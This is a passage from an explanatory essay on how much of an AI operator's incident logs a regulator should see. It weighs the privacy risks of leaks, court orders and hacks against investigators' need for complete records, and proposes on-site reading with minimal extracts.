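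Freedom-of-information laws usually exempt personal data, but staff can release it by mistake. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a request for the number of officers and staff at each rank. The spreadsheet it sent contained a hidden sheet with the surnames, initials, ranks and locations of more than 9,000 people, and a website published it. The UK's data protection regulator later fined the police £750,000. A clinic group that sends its regulator a spreadsheet of totals should check that the file doesn't also contain the rows used to calculate them, or send the totals as plain text.

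Parliaments can publish what agencies would have kept confidential. On 23 November 2026, Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Information Age used them to reconstruct the government's response. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, among others, learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

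The public had good reason to want this information, and the passages that Information Age quotes reveal nothing about patients. But the documents came out only 74 days after OpenAI's first email, and some were text messages that officials sent during the incident. If somebody at a clinic's regulator had attached a log to one of those emails, an official preparing the documents would have had to notice and remove it. Staff can reduce this risk by referring to event numbers in their correspondence and leaving the log entries in the secure room.

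Encryption doesn't protect data if a court can demand the key. In 2013 American investigators wanted the communications of one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. A court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected everyone's traffic. Levison first supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print, and the court held him in contempt. He eventually gave up the keys and closed the service. An operator with a separate key for each event could hand over only the keys to the relevant events. A regulator that has destroyed its own copies can't hand them over, though the court can still turn to the operator.

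Regulators also get hacked. Attackers were in the systems of the UK's Electoral Commission, which regulates political donations, from August 2021 to October 2022. They had access to copies of the electoral registers with the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The Commission kept these copies partly to check whether donors were eligible. It may have needed to look people up, but keeping the registers with local councils and searching them there would have given attackers much less to steal.

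### How much an investigator should see

The case for wide access holds even if operators are honest. OpenAI may have chosen its first transcripts in good faith, but a search for known signs of an intrusion finds only activity that somebody already knows how to recognise. Operators' monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ezell and colleagues write that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

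Some of what investigators need contains little or no patient data. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators should also be able to see how an organisation changed its system after launch, which risks it had accepted, and who approved what. The clinic group could hand over its records of these decisions in full, and they might help investigators understand the fault better than another hundred bookings would.

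The case for narrow access is that copies can spread beyond the full control of the operator or the regulator, and the people described in them usually have no say. Operators also have an interest in making this argument, and Wang's criticism of OpenAI's redactions shows that a company can remove too much in the name of privacy, whatever its motives. But patients' privacy is still worth protecting when the clinic group also benefits.

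The two sides agree more than they seem to, because an investigator can read widely and take very little away. In a somewhat similar arrangement, NTSB investigators can listen to an entire cockpit recording, but the law forbids them to publish the audio, and they release only a transcript of the relevant parts. The clinic's regulator could read all 1,200 entries on site and leave with only event numbers, counts and perhaps a dozen entries with the names removed.

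| Risk | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator shows only helpful entries | Read the full log and trace a sample from another organisation's record | Both records miss the same action |
| The operator censors the findings | Let it object only to personal data and trade secrets, and have an outsider settle disputes | A dispute delays a warning to patients |
| An official looks up an acquaintance | Record every search and have someone outside the case review it | The official stumbles on the name while reading |
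| Another agency or parliament obtains the material | Keep entries out of emails and reports | An inspector's notes describe a patient too closely |
| A court demands a key | Use independent keys for each event | The court orders the operator to open everything |
| Someone hacks the regulator | Keep no copy of the log, and set a deletion date for extracts | Someone hacks the operator instead |

Reading on site is much less useful if the regulator suspects fraud, because the clinic group controls the computer and could show the inspector a falsified log. In that case, the regulator should take a full copy before announcing what it is looking for, store it with a court or another independent body, and read it there under the same conditions. This creates the kind of copy that narrow access is meant to avoid, but it seems better than leaving the only evidence with an organisation that may want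 to change it.
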